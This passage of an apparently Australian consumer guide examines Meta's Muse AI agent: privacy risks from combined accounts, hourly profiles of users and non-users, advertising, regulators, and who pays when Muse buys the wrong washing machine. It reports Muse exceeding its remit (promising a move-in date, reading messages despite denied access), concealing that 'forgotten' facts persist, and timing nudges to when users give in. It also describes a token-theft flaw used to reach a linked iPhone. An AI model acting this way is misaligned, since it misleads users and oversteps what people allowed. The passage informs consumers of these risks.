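Australians could run into the same problem with a standing permission to answer emails. Someone looking for a rental might want Muse to ask real estate agents about parking, and find that it has also promised an agent that they will move in on 1 February. Approving each message takes longer but prevents this.

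### What several accounts reveal together

A person's accounts can reveal much more together than separately. Suppose a user connects Gmail, realestate.com.au, SWEAT and Kogan to Muse, and each connector shares the user's activity. Within a month, the user switches from high-intensity workouts to gentler ones, looks for a home with a second bedroom, buys a cot and receives an email confirming an appointment at a clinic. Kogan would have a record only of the cot and realestate.com.au only of the property search, but Muse could infer from the combined data that the user is probably pregnant.

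Muse could use this knowledge to leave out flats with steep stairs without being asked. But it could also disclose something private while trying to help, much as it gave out Robb's address. When contacting a real estate agent, Muse might explain that the renter needs a lift because of a pregnancy, or mention a maximum budget that the renter would rather keep private. *Meta Muse AI agent goes live in Singapore as concerns deepen* (Siew, 2026) describes Muse as searching through a user's data, from email to apps, to complete a task. The user may not expect a detail from one account to appear in a message sent from another.

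An attacker who takes over Muse could also reach several services at once. In September, the security researcher Patrick Wardle disclosed a flaw in Muse's Mac app that let malicious software already on the computer steal the token used to control the agent. *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) reports that Wardle used a compromised session to locate a linked iPhone. This shows how Muse can extend a break-in on a Mac to another device. Meta fixed the flaw within a day.

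Users can reduce both risks by connecting an account only when a task needs it. A renter who only wants a list of homes does not need to connect SWEAT. Disconnecting an account later may not help as much, because Muse may already have made notes from it.

### The profiles Muse keeps

TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) examined Muse's internal instructions and found that the agent updates profiles of the user and the user's contacts every hour, using chats and any messages and emails it has read. The profiles can cover how people met, their shared interests and disputes, and the "tensions and alliances" in a social group. WIRED reported similar findings, and Tech Times' *Meta's Muse AI Has a 'Page' for Everyone in Your Life* (2026) summarises them.

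Muse's instructions also require it to infer goals that the user hasn't stated and to learn which prompts the user responds to. In one internal example, a user "responds better to short nudges after 10 PM". Muse could use this knowledge to time exercise reminders for someone following a SWEAT program. But the same knowledge could help sell things, and a person who gives in more easily late at night might not want sale reminders then.

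Meta did not dispute TIME's findings. A spokesperson said Muse remembers what matters to users, including information they choose to share about others, so that it can be helpful. Meta also says users can tell Muse to forget specific things.

But when a user asks Muse to forget a fact, it may remove the fact from its notes while the message that contained it stays in the chat. According to TIME, Muse is instructed not to point this out. A user who asks it to forget a medical appointment may therefore wrongly believe that the information is gone. The original email would presumably also remain in Gmail, where Muse could read it again.

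TIME found the instructions in files and session logs that users can open in Muse's file browser. Users can also ask Muse to export a copy of its files. Meta says it made the files accessible on purpose. This is unusually open for a consumer product and lets Australians check what Muse has recorded about them, but many users probably don't know the files exist.

### People who never signed up

Muse can also profile people who don't use it. If a user's sister emails them about her divorce, Muse may add the divorce to a profile of her. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, warns that non-users have no way to opt out. Meta says users choose what to share about others, but that doesn't mean the sister has consented.

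In one case, a user and Meta disagree about whether he gave consent. *Meta's Muse AI agent is a commercial surveillance network* (Walsh, 2026) cites the journalist Jason Aten, who reported that Muse read and synchronised private messages although he had denied it access. Meta responds that its Messages integration works only if the user turns it on and grants Full Disk Access, a Mac setting that lets an app read most of the files on the computer. Walsh, a harsh critic of Meta, believes Aten but offers no further evidence about the incident.

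Australia's Privacy Act gives the sister some rights, but they may be hard to use. People can generally ask an organisation for the personal information it holds about them and have errors corrected. The Act doesn't usually apply to individuals who handle information for personal or household purposes, so she would have to approach Meta, not her sibling. Meta might refuse to hand over the profile because doing so would also reveal the sibling's private conversations. If Meta introduces its planned encryption, it could argue that it cannot read the profile.

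Health information has stronger protection under the Act, and an organisation usually needs the person's consent to collect it. A SWEAT member can consent to sharing their own workouts, but it is less clear how consent would work when a friend mentions an illness in an email and Muse records it in the friend's profile.

### Advertising and training

The American privacy organisation EPIC questions Meta's motives in *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*, which notes that many people suspect Muse is another way for Meta to gather as much personal data as possible. Meta makes most of its money from advertising, and data on people's purchases and housing plans would be valuable to advertisers.

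Meta says it does not share Muse data with its advertising system or with other users' agents, though outsiders can't easily verify this. Shops can still tell Meta about sales, and many online retailers do so through Meta's advertising tools to measure how well their advertisements work. A person who buys a cot through Muse could therefore see cot advertisements on Instagram even if Meta keeps its promise.

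Walsh says that Meta uses conversations and Muse's actions to improve its models unless the user opts out. Meta removes identifying information first, but it is still worth checking the opt-out setting before connecting an email or fitness account.

TIME also found an instruction that Muse agents on different virtual machines "teach each other through shared lessons". This appears to conflict with Meta's claim that each user's machine is isolated. Meta says it uses de-identified lessons to improve the product as a whole, and that the machines do not exchange them directly. Both statements can be true, since isolation prevents one user's agent from opening another's files but doesn't prevent Meta from collecting lessons from every agent.

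The privacy risk depends on how well Muse removes identifying details. "Short reminders work better in the evening" reveals little about anyone, but "A vet in a small Tasmanian town prefers to look at rentals after night shifts" might identify someone without naming them.

### What regulators have said

The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, spoke to Meta about its legal responsibilities before Muse launched in the UK. In the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), chief executive Paul Arnold said that users "and the wider public" must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. The wider public seems to include people who appear in someone else's Muse. Meta also agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme, which will let the ICO examine the product and user feedback as Muse develops. In the statement, the ICO did not approve Muse or declare that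 it complies with the law.

In its own statement on launch day, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, said that AI agents must follow the same consumer protection rules as any other product (CMA, 2026). Companies must not mislead customers or leave out key information, and their terms must be fair. Eight days earlier, the CMA and ICO had joined the UK's financial and communications regulators in writing to ministers about personal AI agents.

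This pressure seems to have had some effect. Meta revised Muse's UK terms during talks with the CMA, according to Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026), although the CMA did not say which clauses changed. Bambridge (2026) compared the UK and US terms in *Meta’s UK rollout for its Muse AI agent exposes it to more liability* and found that Meta is responsible for more of Muse's mistakes in the UK.

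The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, which enforces the Privacy Act, does not appear to have commented publicly on Muse. Meta's promises to Britain's ICO don't bind the company in Australia. Meta could still offer Australians the same terms and controls, and an Australian regulator could use the British commitments as a starting point.

### When Muse buys the wrong washing machine

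In an invented example, someone in Hobart with a laundry cupboard 62 cm deep asks Muse for a front-loading washing machine that fits and costs less than A$900. Muse finds one for A$849 but overlooks its listed depth of 67 cm. The approval request gives the shop, model and price, and the user agrees. The machine arrives in working order, but the cupboard door won't close.

The user would normally contact the shop first. Under the Australian Consumer Law, goods must be of acceptable quality, match their description and suit any purpose the buyer has made known to the seller. A shop's terms can't remove these guarantees. If the problem is major, the buyer can choose a refund or a replacement. But this machine works and matches its listing, and the law generally doesn't entitle buyers to a refund just because they chose the wrong product.

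The user therefore depends on the shop's returns policy. Shops can decide whether to accept change-of-mind returns and can set conditions, such as an unopened box or a collection fee. If the shop charges A$80 to collect the machine, Muse's mistake costs the user at least that much. On a website with several sellers, such as Kogan's, the user should also check whose policy applies.

The answer changes if something else went wrong:

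| What went wrong | Whom to contact first | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Muse overlooked the correct depth | The shop, under its returns policy | The machine matches the listing |
| The listing gave the wrong depth | The shop | The machine doesn't match its description |
| The shop delivered another model | The shop, then the card provider | The user didn't receive what they ordered |
| The machine stopped working after a week | The shop | It is probably not of acceptable quality |
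| Muse ordered without approval | The payment provider, the shop and Meta | The payment may be unauthorised |

A connector could also strengthen the user's case. If Muse sent the shop's system the requirement that the machine fit a 62 cm space, and the system recommended this one, the user could argue that the shop knew the purpose. If Muse searched only for front-loaders under A$900, the shop knew nothing about the cupboard. The user would need to know exactly what Muse sent, and a chat message saying "I found one that fits" wouldn't show that.

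#### Claiming from Meta

Muse made the mistake, so the user might reasonably expect Meta to pay the A$80. It is unclear how much responsibility Meta accepts under its Australian terms. AiNews' *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions* reports that users of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that Meta acquired, are solely responsible for what their agents do or fail to do. Muse's terms may differ from Moltbook's, and they already vary between the UK and the United States.

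Australian law could override such a term. The Australian Consumer Law requires businesses to provide services to consumers with due care and skill, and courts can strike out unfair terms in standard contracts. The user could argue that a careful shopping service would check the one measurement it received. Meta could reply that it warned the user to review Muse's work and that the user approved the order.

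The argument might also depend on whether the user pays for Muse. A subscriber who pays US$20 a month is buying a service in the ordinary sense, but the guarantee of care and skill is less certain to apply to someone on the free plan.

A person who buys things for a client generally has legal duties to that client, but EPIC points out that the word "agent" can mislead people into thinking an AI agent is also obliged to act in its user's best interest. Any claim would have to be against Meta, and few people would go to court over A$80. A state consumer affairs office or tribunal would be cheaper, if it could deal with the complaint.

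#### Disputing the payment

A chargeback, in which the bank reverses a card payment under the card network's rules, probably won't help. Banks usually consider chargebacks when the customer didn't authorise a payment, or when the goods never arrived or didn't match their description. Here the user approved the payment and received the machine in the listing.

If Muse had ordered without approval, the user would have a better case. Most Australian banks follow the ePayments Code, which limits customers' liability for unauthorised transactions. But the code doesn't treat a payment as unauthorised if someone else made it with the customer's knowledge and consent. A bank might argue that the user consented by giving Muse access to a digital wallet, and the user could reply that this covered only purchases they had approved. The Toronto keyboard sale involved much the same disagreement about what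 a permission covers.

The payment method could complicate a dispute. The shop may see only a single-use virtual card, while the user's bank sees a charge from the wallet provider, so the user might have to start with the wallet provider. PPC Land reports that an inspection of Muse's code found three separate checkout paths, and the dispute procedure could differ between them.

#### What the law leaves unsettled

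Muse's involvement probably doesn't invalidate the sale. Under Australia's electronic transactions laws, automated systems can form a contract without a person reviewing every step. The same laws sometimes let people withdraw an input error, such as typing 11 instead of 1, if the shop's system gave them no chance to correct it, but that rule covers errors by people. Even if a court extended it to Muse, most checkouts let the buyer review the order, and choosing an unsuitable machine is arguably not an input error.

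It is harder to say what the user agreed to. If the approval request included the 67 cm depth, it would be fair to expect the user to notice it. If it gave only a model number, the user approved a price and trusted Muse to check the size. Australian courts would have to decide whether approval covers every detail of the product or only those shown on the screen.

Until then, users can best protect themselves by saving the original request, the approval screen and the shop's listing before it changes. If Muse's audit trail includes the product details Muse read, it could also show whether the wrong depth came from the shop or from Muse.
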